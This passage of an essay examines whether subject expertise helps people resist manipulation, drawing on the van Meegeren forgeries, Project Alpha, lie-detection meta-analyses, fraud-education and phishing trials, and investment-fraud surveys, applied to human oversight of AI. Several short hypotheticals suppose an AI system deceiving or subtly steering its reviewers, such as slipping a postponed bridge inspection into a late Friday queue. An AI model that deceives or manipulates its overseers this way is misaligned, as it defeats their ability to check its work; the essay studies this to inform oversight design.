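Accounts differ on how far van Meegeren tailored the forgery to Bredius personally. Richardson attributes the theories to Vermeer scholars in general, and the Dutch-language magazine Streven describes the Italian journey as a vague hypothesis that had been around for years. The art historian Larry Silver, writing in caa.reviews, gives weight to Bredius's own search for the influence of Catholicism and Caravaggio. Van Meegeren had certainly targeted Bredius before. For a fake Vermeer from about 1932, showing a gentleman and a lady at a keyboard instrument, he took details from the *Allegory of Faith*, a real Vermeer that Bredius had discovered. Bredius called that fake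 a masterpiece too, but several galleries turned it down despite his certificate.

The *Allegory of Faith* also complicates the idea that Bredius knew too much. He had owned this religious painting, whose theatrical baroque style is quite unlike that of the *Emmaus*, and The New York Review of Books finds it amazing that he could forget what Vermeer's religious art looked like. He knew enough to doubt the *Emmaus*, but his theory seems to have mattered more to him.

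Once he had spoken, other leading art historians accepted his judgment, and the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam bought the painting for 520,000 guilders. The painting then became a standard for judging the next discovery, so van Meegeren's later "Vermeers" only had to resemble his earlier one, and they got steadily worse. Asked later why he hadn't tried harder on one of them, he said that "they sold just the same". The war helped him, since museums had put their treasures into storage and specialists couldn't easily compare the new pictures with the old. The fraud came to light only in 1945, when police arrested him for selling one of the forgeries to Hermann Göring and he confessed to forgery to escape the charge of collaboration. Few people believed him until he painted another one under guard.

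Not every expert was fooled. Joseph Duveen's art dealership later produced documents to show that it had judged the *Emmaus* a fake. It had bought forged Vermeers about ten years earlier, and that may have made it more careful, as being caught out helped Sagarin's students. CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting* reports that Willy Auping, a curator at another Dutch museum, wrote in his diary that it was "absurd to believe for one moment" that Vermeer had painted one of the later forgeries. Private doubts like Auping's did not stop the sales. Other experts' deference to Bredius did at least as much damage as his original mistake.

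Showing that expertise made people easier to fool would also require knowing how laypeople would have judged the same painting in 1937. *The Faux Arts*, in The American Scholar, describes the fakes as obvious even to an "inexpert eye", but its writer already knew they were fakes. Visitors to the Rotterdam museum in 1938 stood before the *Emmaus* in chapel-like silence, though they had seen it labeled as a Vermeer. Göring and the rich Dutch collectors who bought the other forgeries weren't scholars, but the experts' approval reassured them.

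Laypeople who saw the *Emmaus* without a label might well have said that it didn't look like a Vermeer, but they might have said the same of *Diana and Her Companions*, which is a real one. It hangs in The Hague, where most visitors walk past it on their way to better-known Vermeers in the same room, according to The New York Review of Books. Even the *Girl with a Pearl Earring* was auctioned in 1882 as the work of an unknown painter. Victor de Stuers, a Dutch cultural official who knew the period well, recognised it as a Vermeer and persuaded a friend to bid, who bought it for the equivalent of about $200.

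## The view that resisting manipulation is a separate skill

When the lawyer brought him the *Emmaus*, Bredius considered whether it looked like a Vermeer. He might have done better to ask why somebody was offering him exactly the kind of picture Vermeer scholars had been hoping to find. A used-car dealer who knew nothing about painting could have asked that question.

On the third view, knowing a subject helps a reviewer judge whether a claim is true, but noticing that someone is trying to steer you takes a different ability. The difference is clearest when every claim is true. Suppose an AI system that schedules bridge maintenance sends an engineer forty requests late on a Friday. Thirty-nine are routine, but one near the end postpones an inspection, with a note that two senior colleagues approved similar postponements last month. The engineer checks the figures, finds them correct and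 approves the request, though on a Monday morning she would have insisted on the inspection. She needed to notice the request's timing, its place in the queue and the mention of her colleagues, which her engineering training had not prepared her to do.

Some of the earlier evidence fits this view. Markopolos was a certified fraud examiner as well as a financial analyst, and Sagarin's students learned to spot fake authorities without learning anything about the products they advertised. In a 2026 experiment on persuasion, willingness to think hard predicted resistance while knowledge of the subject did not.

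### Project Alpha

People who hold this view have a favourite story, which began in 1979, when the aircraft manufacturer James S. McDonnell gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 for a laboratory to study psychic powers. The physicist Peter Phillips ran it and looked for people who could bend metal with their minds. James Randi, a professional magician with a second career exposing fake psychics, offered to help.

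According to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*, Randi sent Phillips a list of precautions. The scientists should give a subject only one test object at a time. They should never let subjects change the procedure, and they should distrust sudden demands, which might be setting up a trick. Randi also advised having a conjuror present and offered to come at his own expense. Phillips answered that he could run proper experiments without him.

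Randi had meanwhile arranged for two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, to approach the laboratory separately and pose as psychics. They performed there for more than 120 hours, according to a *Washington Post* article reprinted in the CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983). The spoons and keys on the laboratory's table usually carried paper tags on loops of string. After the scientists had measured the objects, the magicians swapped the tags, so that a spoon seemed to have changed shape. In another test, Edwards took a stapled envelope into a quiet room, pulled out the staples, looked at the picture inside and put the staples back. Once, after he lost a staple in the dark, he asked to feel the envelope again, announced what was in it and ripped it open himself so that nobody would notice the missing staple, and the scientists recorded a success.

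Phillips believed that his background in physics and electronics equipped him for this research. Stanley Krippner, a former president of the Parapsychological Association, writes in his review of *The Project Alpha Papers* (2016) that the two magicians climbed into the laboratory through a window one night and left fake signs of psychic activity for the staff to find. Phillips guessed what had happened and told a colleague that "a couple of young rascals" had got in and tricked the laboratory. But he couldn't see why they would want to, so he said nothing to his staff. Randi had told the pair to confess if anyone asked them directly whether they were faking, but nobody asked.

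In August 1981 Phillips showed a videotape of Shaw and Edwards at a convention of parapsychologists, who were sceptical. He had also heard a rumour that the two men were tricksters. The laboratory then adopted Randi's precautions, the apparent powers vanished, and the work with the pair ended in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983. Phillips told the *Post* that he had at one point been "80 percent sure" the powers were real and that he should have accepted Randi's help earlier.

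Phillips (2015), in *The Project Alpha Papers*, complains that most accounts leave out the later experiments, in which the laboratory prevented fraud and found no psychic effects. He also points out that he had told the convention the tape was not proof. That is fair, but he acknowledges that the laboratory added words such as "apparently" to its first paper only after discussing the results with Randi.

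The story shows that scientific training can fail against trickery that a magician could predict in a letter. It is weaker evidence that only someone with a special skill could have caught the pair. The staff of a laboratory for psychic research presumably hoped to find psychics, and that hope may have misled them more than any lack of skill. Several people who weren't magicians had doubts, including the parapsychologists at the convention and a physicist who, according to Krippner, "saw what was going on right away". And Randi's precautions, such as having only one spoon on the table so that nobody could swap its tag with another's, didn't require the scientists to become any better at spotting tricks.

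### Are professionals better at spotting lies?

If spotting deception is a skill, people who deal with liars at work have had plenty of chances to learn it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people, most often students, each judged 16 statements that lasted just under a minute. Half the statements were usually lies, and the judges had to decide on the spot. Overall, judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

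Nineteen of the studies gave the same statements to ordinary participants and to people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. The professionals did no better, scoring 0.025 of a standard deviation lower. Across all the studies, professionals were right 54.5% of the time and other people 53.3%, but adjusting for differences in the studies' methods reduced the gap to half a percentage point. The professionals were more suspicious without being better at telling lies from truths, and judged 52% of statements to be true where others judged 56% to be true.

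Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached the same conclusion about professionals from 108 studies with 16,537 participants. They also found that neither confidence nor experience was significantly related to accuracy, so an organisation can't use either to find people who are good at spotting lies.

People may fail to catch lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are hardly any signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compares the two explanations and mostly supports the second, finding that liars and truth tellers behave almost alike. People associate lying with an impression of incompetence. A reviewer who relies on that impression will have little reason to doubt a language model, which rarely sounds incompetent. Detectives, like many overseers, often lack feedback on their mistakes.

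An ability this weak would be of little use to an overseer. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 reports from an AI system are deceptive, and the reviewer can tell deceptive reports from honest ones only as well as the people in these experiments could. The reviewer will object to about 5 of the deceptive reports and about 386 of the honest ones. Anyone who had to investigate all those objections would soon stop taking them seriously.

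But judging a stranger's manner for a minute is an odd test of resistance to manipulation, because overseers often have records to check and days to check them. Bond and DePaulo note that when people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or another person. Aamodt and Custer likewise say that judgements outside the laboratory often depend on whether a story makes sense and agrees with earlier statements.

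This preserves the idea that there is an ability to catch liars, but it somewhat weakens the claim that the ability is separate from subject knowledge. Someone had to know how options work to see that Madoff's story made no sense.

### Can people learn to resist?

Even if police work doesn't teach people to resist manipulation, a good lesson might. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) tested this on 1,976 American adults in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* They randomly assigned some to watch a three-minute video, others to read the same material, and the rest to receive no lesson. The lesson described five tactics: promising enormous returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating a sense of urgency, and offering gifts or discounts so that the target feels obliged. The trial is a good test of the third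 view because the lesson mainly explained how fraudsters persuade people and included very little about how investments work.

Participants then read two fraudulent investment pitches, adapted from real ones, and a legitimate one from a large brokerage firm. They rated how likely they would be to invest in each, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson were assigned a reminder, which gave the same material in the other format. Everyone took the test again after six months, with some new pitches added.

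| | Fraudulent pitches, immediately | Legitimate pitch, immediately | Fraudulent pitches, six months later | Legitimate pitches, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| One lesson | 3.0 to 3.2 | 4.5 to 4.8 | 5.6 to 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Lesson and reminder | – | – | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The lesson immediately cut interest in the frauds by about 40%. Interest in the legitimate investment fell much less, so participants had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had disappeared. Participants assigned the reminder were 9.5% less willing to invest in the frauds than those who had no lesson, though they still preferred the frauds to the legitimate investments.

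Even the immediate effect may overstate how well the lesson would work elsewhere, because the pitches used several of the tactics participants had just learned about and nobody had money at stake.

At six months, almost all the benefit of the reminder went to the two-thirds of participants who knew most about finance. If resisting manipulation had nothing to do with subject knowledge, a lesson about persuasion should have helped the rest too. However, Burke and colleagues found the same pattern for general cognitive ability, so the participants who benefited may have been good at learning from short lessons. Among the third with the lowest cognitive ability, those who only read the text rated their own chance of losing money on the frauds lower than similar people who had received no lesson rated theirs.

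Results from a workplace are more discouraging. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. The researchers studied the annual cybersecurity course and "embedded" training, which teaches employees about phishing when they fall for a simulated attack.

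UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that employees who had recently taken the annual course were about as likely to fall for simulated phishing emails as those who hadn't. Training brought an *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*, according to heise online's headline. SC Media UK's *Research: Awareness Training Shows Common Failures* reports that 56% of employees clicked at least one malicious link over eight months, and one person fell for every simulation.

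The training failed partly because hardly anyone paid attention to the lessons. In their conference presentation *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff and Mirian (2025) concluded that training "as deployed" doesn't work and that people don't spend time on it. The trial therefore can't rule out that a course would help if people studied it.

The two trials also measured different things. Burke's participants had only to judge an investment pitch, and many had just heard about fraud, while the hospital's employees were working through their email. A nurse may know what a phishing message looks like and still click on one because she is thinking about a patient and it doesn't occur to her to check. Overseers who approve dozens of honest reports a day are in much the same position as those employees.

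### Does experience with AI help?

Regular users of AI systems might learn to recognise when a system is misleading them. The most encouraging evidence comes from a related task, telling AI writing from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks ...*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and say which ones AI had written. Frequent users of language models did very well without special training or feedback. The majority vote of five of them misjudged only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or "humanized" to avoid detection.

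A majority vote can be more accurate than the people voting, but these readers must also have been good individually. If their mistakes were independent, five people who were each right 93% of the time would produce about one wrong majority in 300. An individual accuracy of 93% is far above the 54% in the lie-detection experiments, probably because AI writing of the time had recognisable habits. The readers relied heavily on particular words, along with subtler features of the text, whereas a liar's behaviour gives an observer very little to learn to recognise.

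The experiment included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may have different habits. More importantly, an overseer usually already knows that a machine wrote the report and needs to know whether to believe it. A false report can be written in exactly the same style as a true one.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that problem. In its online experiment, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They gave an answer, saw an AI suggestion that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then answered again. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had counted most, shown as highlighted data, a bar chart or a written explanation.

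When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, those with experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those without it. But experienced participants were also slightly less willing to accept correct advice (47.1% against 51.0%). These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.39 for the experienced group and 0.27 for the others. Experienced participants were therefore slightly better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and also slightly more suspicious of advice in general.

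The format of the explanation mattered more. Written explanations misled people without AI experience 73.3% of the time, but experienced people only 36.9% of the time. Bar charts misled experienced people most, at 59.0%. With a bar chart, they followed wrong advice more often than right advice, which they accepted only 53.0% of the time. Perhaps they had learned to distrust fluent text but still thought of charts as data.

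If so, experience with AI taught them to resist one form of presentation, not manipulation in general. But the evidence is thin. The analysis was exploratory, only 63 people saw bar charts, and each saw just four wrong suggestions. The charts and written explanations also came from a later round of the study, which used a different AI system. None of the participants was an expert on student support, and nobody had designed the wrong suggestions to deceive them.

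Most participants also did not read the explanations closely. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation as an attention test, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. A persuasive format may work on people who barely look at the content.

### A rare talent or a stock of known tricks?

Averages could hide a few talented people. The Jury Expert's *Looking for Lying in All the Wrong Places* (2015) cites a study that tested how well 13,000 people could spot lies and found 31 who were good at it, or about one in 420.

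With so many people, luck alone would produce some excellent scores. If each of the 13,000 judged ten statements, with a 54% chance of being right about each, about 260 would get at least nine right. If those 260 took a second test of the same kind, about five would do it again. Whether 31 people are evidence of talent therefore depends on how many tests they had to pass and how hard the tests were.

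Bond and DePaulo later looked for people with a general talent for detecting lies in data from 142 laboratory studies with 19,801 judges. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that virtually everyone, experienced or not, did no better than chance would predict. Any such talent is too rare or too weak for an organisation to count on finding it in a job interview.

Randi had a different kind of ability. He knew how people fake metal-bending, which is itself a sort of domain expertise, like the pharmacist's knowledge of how people get doses wrong. It might not have helped him spot a forged Vermeer or a false options statement, but he could pass it on to others through instructions and equipment.

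Krippner describes a case in which this worked. The Scottish parapsychologist John Beloff and his colleague Deborah Delanoy were studying a young man who said he could bend metal inside a sealed cube. He worked on the cube at home, and when he brought it back they could find no sign of tampering. They sent it to Randi, who told them someone had taken it apart and reassembled it. Once they knew that, they could see how. Randi then made an identical cube fraud-proof and supplied a second protected object, and the young man never managed to bend either.

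## Do the fraud figures show that knowledge is dangerous?

Some surveys have found that victims of investment fraud knew more about investing than other people did, which may suggest that knowledge makes people easier to fool. These surveys are more realistic than most of the experiments described so far, because the manipulators were real criminals and the victims lost their own money. But nobody controlled who encountered a criminal.

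### Victims who scored higher than everyone else

The best-known figures come from the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study Final Report* (2006). A team led by the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis surveyed 165 people who had lost at least $1,000 to investment or lottery fraud, along with 150 randomly selected adults over 45 who served as the non-victims. The team had verified the victims' losses. Self-reports alone would have missed many victims, because only 20% to 60% admitted to having been defrauded, depending on how the interviewer asked.

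The survey included eight questions about finance. Victims of lottery fraud scored lower than non-victims, but victims of investment fraud scored higher. The team had expected victims to score lower, partly because some victims in its focus groups had called themselves "financially clueless". The table gives the average scores and the share of each group that answered three of the questions correctly.

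| Group | Average score | Knew that mutual funds don't guarantee a return | Knew that bond prices fall when interest rates rise | Knew that diversifying reduces risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud victims | 57.8% | 73% | 54% | 34% |
| Likely active investors | 48.3% | 55% | 36% | 38% |
| All non-victims | 41.0% | 39% | 27% | 29% |
| Lottery fraud victims | 31.5% | 31% | 6% | 10% |

The team classed 73 of the non-victims as "likely active investors" to check whether the victims scored higher simply because they were investors. Each of the 73 met at least two of five conditions: consulting a financial planner, consulting a stockbroker, having a retirement plan, having a degree, and earning more than $75,000 a year. A well-paid graduate could therefore count as a likely active investor without owning any shares, whereas everyone in the victim group had put money into something they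 believed was an investment.

The victims scored 9.5 percentage points higher than the likely active investors, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. (The report's text gives the difference as "almost 20" points, which doesn't match its own table.) Four questions about stocks, mutual funds and bonds account for nearly all of the difference. People learn such facts by buying investments or by listening to someone selling them. The victims took the test after the fraud, so some may have learned the answers during the fraud or after it.

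None of the groups knew much. The investment victims got fewer than five of the eight questions right, while random guessing would average about 43%. Only a third of these victims knew that diversifying reduces risk, the fact on the list most likely to have limited their losses.

The sample is also a problem. A call centre for fraud victims supplied the victims' names in several non-random lists, and 78% of the non-victims refused to answer the survey, compared with 50% of the investment victims. If people who know a lot about money and have avoided fraud are also quick to hang up on strangers, the non-victims who took part would have scored lower than non-victims in general.

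Pratkanis's team offered three explanations for the result. Victims may have known enough but failed to use that knowledge when they needed it. They may have fallen into what the team calls the "expert snare", in which a fraudster praises the target's expertise so that the target is embarrassed to ask basic questions. Or knowing about investments may not help people resist persuasion. The team preferred this third explanation, which is close to the view that resisting manipulation is a separate skill. The survey can't show which explanation is right. Early drafts included fraudulent pitches to see how victims and non-victims would react, but the team cut them because the survey was too long.

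### A much-quoted claim

Three years later, *The psychology of scams* (2009) seemed to confirm the American result. Psychologists at the University of Exeter wrote the report for the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's consumer protection agency. The summary states that scam victims "often have better than average background knowledge" of the scam's subject, such as lotteries or investments. Little evidence supports this claim, though people have quoted it ever since.

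For investments, the psychologists cited a 2007 dissertation by Shadel and Schweitzer-Pak, who appear to be two of the five members of Pratkanis's team, so it is probably not independent evidence. The psychologists also quoted three of the 25 victims they had interviewed. One had dealt with London stockbrokers, one had worked for years in the industry the scam involved, and one had "a little bit of knowledge" about stables. Some knowledge didn't save these people, but the quotations can't show that victims know more than average, because the psychologists had no comparable interviews with people who had escaped. The American focus groups had given the opposite impression.

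The report concludes that a questionnaire confirmed what the interviews had suggested. The questionnaire went out in two versions and produced 219 usable replies, including about two dozen from people who called themselves victims. The psychologists list scales for greed and other strong feelings, trust in authority, problems with maths and several other weaknesses, but none for background knowledge. The second version did ask people whether they had "a lot of background knowledge" of the scam's topic, but the report gives no result for that question. The question also measured how much people thought they knew, and Atir and colleagues found that this can have the opposite effect from actual knowledge.

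The psychologists also ran an experiment that could have tested the claim about lotteries. They posted 10,000 imitation prize-draw letters, half to the general public and half to people on a commercial list of postal-lottery players. If experience of lotteries makes people vulnerable, the lottery players should have shown more interest in the prize. The report compares eight versions of the letter, and people who had responded to a scam before with people who hadn't, but it doesn't compare the two mailing lists, so the published results aren't evidence for or against the claim.

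The psychologists were more careful in their conclusions than in their summary, attributing the lottery claim to their interviews and writing only that experienced players "may be" more likely to fall for such a scam. Playing lotteries is also better evidence that someone likes them than that they understand them.

### The exposure problem

A simpler explanation for the American result is that fraudsters may more often target people who know about investing, much as drug companies target doctors. Suppose a town has 300 investors and 700 other adults. Fraudsters prefer people with savings, so each investor gets ten fraudulent pitches a year and everyone else gets one. Because investors know the subject, they fall for only 1% of pitches, while the others fall for 3%.

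| | Investors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 700 |
| Pitches each | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of falling for any one pitch | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of becoming a victim during the year | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% | 3% |
| Victims | about 29 | 21 |

Investors make up 30% of the town but about 58% of the victims, though they are a third as likely to fall for any one pitch. Suppose that investors average five right answers on an eight-question test and everyone else averages three. The victims would then average 4.2 and the non-victims 3.6. A survey of this town would show that fraud victims know more about finance, even though knowledge protects everyone who has it. Investors become more likely than other people to be victims once they get more than about three times as many pitches, so this kind of result doesn't require ten.

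The same thing can happen among investors if those who know most also listen to the most sales pitches. Pratkanis's team found that the investment victims were more likely than the likely active investors to have been to a free investment seminar and to read material from sales agents they didn't know. Someone who often goes to such seminars will learn how bond prices work but will also meet more fraudsters.

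Investors may face better pitches as well as more of them. The team analysed 128 transcripts of undercover recordings in which fraudsters believed they were talking to elderly customers. Investment frauds used more persuasion tactics in total than any other type of fraud, and they often involved several conversations about the victim's personal life, which let the caller adapt the pitch. So even if we knew how many pitches each person received, a higher success rate against investors could mean that fraudsters were trying harder.

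Differences in exposure can also make knowledge look more protective than it is. *Financial Literacy and Fraud Detection* (Engels, Kumar and Philip, 2019) analysed a survey of 5,698 American adults and concluded that knowledgeable people are better at detecting fraud. An increase of one standard deviation in financial knowledge was associated with a rise of 3 percentage points in the probability of detection. However, the survey asked only whether anyone had used, or tried to use, one of the person's accounts without permission in the past five years. The paper counted a "yes" as a fraud detected, but another researcher could count it as a fraud suffered and conclude that knowledge attracts criminals.

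Their reading assumes, as they acknowledge, that everyone is about equally likely to be a target, which seems doubtful. Of the people who used none of eight common types of financial product, 15% reported misuse of an account, compared with 57% of those who used all eight. The researchers adjusted for the number of types, but two people with the same types of product can differ greatly in how many cards they carry and how often they use them. And a thief who copies a card number doesn't have to persuade its owner of anything, so noticing the theft on a bank statement is different from resisting manipulation. *Financial literacy and fraud detection* (Wei, Peng and Wu, 2021) reports that in Chinese data, detection rises with financial literacy. It also rises with participation in economic activities, as it would if people who do more business run into more fraud.

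### When everyone has met a fraudster

Studying only people whom a fraudster has approached reduces the problem. *Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,375 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. About 650 had ignored the approach and 719 had responded. Of those who responded, 307 lost money.

The most relevant results are for "opportunity" scams, which promise something good, such as an investment, a prize, a job or a romance. Men, graduates and people with higher incomes were more likely to lose money to them, but people with higher financial literacy were less likely to. The typical victim therefore resembles the one in the 2006 study, where 69% of the investment victims had a degree compared with 37% of the non-victims, but the link with knowledge is reversed. A degree and a high income are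 evidently poor measures of what someone knows. They may also make larger losses possible, because people who have them tend to have more money to lose.

People who rated themselves as good at everyday money matters were more likely to lose money to "threat" scams, in which the scammer threatens arrest or some other harm unless the victim pays. The researchers' summary is inconsistent about whether actual financial literacy protected people from these scams. Having already heard of the particular scam protected people most, reducing their vulnerability by up to 86%. This fits the evidence from Project Alpha that knowing a trick in advance protects people better than general learning does.

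This is better evidence than the 2006 survey, but it has a selection problem of its own. Everyone in the sample had reported a scam. People who lose money have a clear reason to report it, whereas someone who reports a suspicious email without having lost anything is probably unusually well informed. That alone could make the people who kept their money look more literate. The sample also leaves out victims who never realised they had been cheated, including any expert too confident to suspect fraud.

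The study distinguishes two steps that surveys of victims treat as one. *Exposed to Scams*, by DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, makes the same distinction, separating people who never engage with a scammer from people who engage but recognise the deception in time. In the survey of 1,375 people, those with higher financial literacy were more likely to avoid losing money, but not more likely to ignore opportunity scams in the first place. Similarly, victims in the Exeter psychologists' research reported putting more effort into analysing the offers than non-victims did. The psychologists thought this was because many non-victims throw such letters away almost unread.

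Most people who avoid fraud do so by not engaging with it, but an overseer can't do that. A doctor who has to sign off an AI system's diagnoses must read them, so her protection depends on seeing through a false diagnosis after she has started to consider it. Financial literacy seemed to help people at this same stage of a fraud.

### A guaranteed 25% a year

Another way to equalise exposure is to make everyone the same offer. Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, a study for the foundation of FINRA, the regulator that succeeded the NASD. In September 2025 they asked 1,004 American adults whether they would invest in something that promised a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year for five years. That return would roughly triple their money, and no honest investment can promise it, but 63% said they would definitely or probably invest.

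Investors did worse than non-investors, with 72% saying yes compared with 52%. People earning more than $100,000 also did worse than those earning less than $50,000, at 74% compared with 58%. Among investors, 75% felt sure that they could spot a fraud. On the face of it, this is what we would expect if knowledge exposed people to manipulation.

But the survey included no honest investment for comparison. Someone who never buys investments will turn down a fraudulent one for the same reason he turns down the others. Suppose that 85% of investors and 60% of non-investors would have said yes to an ordinary fund. If we count everyone who didn't say yes to an offer as objecting to it, sensitivity (d′) would be 0.45 for investors and 0.20 for non-investors. Investors would then be better at telling the fraud from the fund, even though they were more willing to buy both. The percentages for the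 ordinary fund are invented, but without real ones we can't tell whether investors are gullible or just interested in investing. Burke and colleagues did include a legitimate investment in their trial of fraud education.

People may also say they would do one thing with a hypothetical offer and do another when they think the offer is real. In the Exeter mailing, some recipients learned at once that the letter was part of a research project, and they said they would be more likely to respond when the prize was large. Others opened what looked like a real prize letter before they found the explanation, and for them the size of the prize made no overall difference. If this also holds for investments, a question about a 25% return may mostly measure how attractive people find that return.

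High earners were more willing than low earners to accept the hypothetical fraudulent offer, but they reported losing money to real fraud only about half as often. Fontes and colleagues found that 14% of people thought they had lost money to fraud in the past year, including 19% of those earning less than $50,000 and 10% of those earning $100,000 or more. The figure was 22% for people who hadn't finished high school and 11% for graduates.

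These figures depend on people admitting their losses, which many of the verified victims in 2006 did not do. But underreporting would explain the difference in income only if high earners were about half as likely as low earners to admit a loss. The figures also cover every kind of fraud, so they don't contradict the finding that richer people lose more often to opportunity scams. In the 2006 study, too, investment fraud victims were richer than non-victims, while lottery fraud victims were poorer. Cryptocurrency owners were an exception to the general pattern in 2025, with 23% reporting a loss, compared with 13% of other people.

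Poorer and less educated people lost money more often, and differences in exposure don't obviously explain why, because they also reported receiving fewer suspicious messages. If they really received fewer fraudulent messages, each one must have been considerably more likely to fool them than the overall figures suggest. But the survey could count only messages that people suspected. Someone who mistakes a fraudulent message for a real one from the bank won't report it as suspicious, so this measure of exposure partly depends on the ability to detect fraud.

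Confidence is just as hard to interpret. Only 42% of the people who had lost money were confident that they could spot a fraud, compared with 76% of everyone else. Confident people may be harder to fool, or victims may have lost their confidence after being defrauded. A survey that measures confidence only after the fraud can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How to separate exposure from susceptibility

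A better study would first test people's knowledge, then send them all the same pitches, some fraudulent and some honest, without telling them which were part of the study. It would record how often each person accepted each kind. If knowledgeable people fell for 1% of fraudulent pitches and others for 3%, as in the imaginary town, sending one fraudulent pitch to each of about 800 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

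The test should also cover two subjects, as McKenzie and colleagues' study of IT professionals and students did. Investors differ from nurses in income, age and appetite for risk, so a difference in how they respond to a fraudulent share offer may have nothing to do with knowing about shares. Both groups should therefore receive a pitch for a worthless medical device as well. Knowledge protects people if investors are relatively better at rejecting the share offer and nurses at rejecting the device, and exposes them more if the pattern is reversed.

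Researchers can't ethically defraud people of their savings to test this. The Exeter psychologists only asked people how tempted they had felt. Employers have more freedom, as the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health showed. A hospital could send fake billing queries and fake drug-safety notices to both its accountants and its pharmacists, then compare which messages each group falls for.

Call lists that police seize from real fraudsters could also provide evidence, because they show whom the fraudster approached as well as who paid. Researchers could compare the financial knowledge of people who paid and people who didn't, who would at least have faced the same caller. They would still be measuring knowledge after the fraud, and the caller might have tried harder with the people who seemed richest.

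### How far retail investors resemble professionals

These surveys compared amateur investors who knew a little with those who knew less, and none tested professionals. Fontes and colleagues counted anyone who owned stocks, bonds, funds, options or cryptocurrency as an investor, however little they owned. In the 2006 study, the knowledgeable group averaged 4.6 correct answers to eight basic questions. A professional fund manager should get all eight right.

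The risk of being defrauded may rise with a little knowledge and fall with much more. Someone who has read two books about options may be easier to interest in a complicated scheme than someone who has read none, while someone who has traded options for twenty years can work out that the scheme is impossible. If so, surveys of the public could find that risk rises with knowledge, and a manager who relied on them would turn away the people most likely to catch the fraud. The private firms that stayed away from Madoff had expert knowledge, but so did some of the fund managers he deceived.

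Professionals also work under different conditions. An investment firm usually requires a second person to approve a large purchase, whereas many fraud victims decide alone. One of the Exeter interviewees hadn't told her husband because she didn't want him "sticking his oar in", and in the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, people who chose not to discuss an opportunity scam with anyone were more likely to lose money to it. A programmer who approves an AI system's code by herself, with nobody to ask and other changes waiting, may know as much as any professional but still work under much the same conditions as a fraud victim who decides alone.

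## Does belonging to the group create the danger?

Talking an investment over with other people helps less if they all heard about it from the same friend. AARP's *Dentist Runs Affinity Fraud Scheme in Austin* describes how Neill, a successful emergency physician, bought into a chain of dental clinics in Texas. The dentist selling the stakes was running a Ponzi scheme and disappeared. Neill couldn't use his medical knowledge to judge whether the business was real, so that knowledge probably neither protected nor exposed him. Being in a neighbouring profession may have exposed him, but so may his regret at having just missed a lucrative investment.

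Experts in a field usually belong to its profession, so membership could cause some of the harm that people blame on expertise. This matters when choosing overseers, because an organisation can sometimes find a reviewer who knows the field but has no ties to the people whose work she reviews.

### How affinity fraud works

Affinity fraud spreads through trust among members of a group. The SEC lists religious and ethnic communities, the elderly and professional groups among the targets of this fraud.

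According to the SEC's *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* (2023), the fraudster often belongs to the group, or pretends to, and convinces a respected leader that the investment is sound. The leader recommends it to others and often becomes a victim too. Because the leader believes the recommendation, even friends who are excellent at spotting lies could notice nothing wrong. The early investors in a Ponzi scheme are just as sincere, because they have received payments and don't know where the money came from.

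Later investors may skip the checks because they assume someone else has made them. Suppose 20 people have already invested, and a newcomer thinks each had a 30% chance of looking up the seller's licence. If they decided independently, the chance that none of them looked is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand, so the newcomer feels safe. But all 20 may have reasoned the same way, in which case nobody looked. The SEC advises people never to invest solely on a fellow member's recommendation, and to check the seller's background even if they know them.

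Victims who discover the fraud often try to settle it within the group instead of going to the authorities, especially if a respected leader helped recruit them. This gives the fraudster more time and leaves other members without a warning.

The SEC (2020) charged a jewellery wholesaler, Gregory Altieri, with running a Ponzi-like scheme that targeted current and retired police officers and firefighters. It alleged that he had raised over $69 million from at least 80 investors by telling them their money would buy jewellery. Police officers see more fraud than most investors do, but that evidently didn't protect the ones who invested. We can't tell from the charges how many officers heard about the offer and declined.

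### What prosecuted Ponzi schemes show

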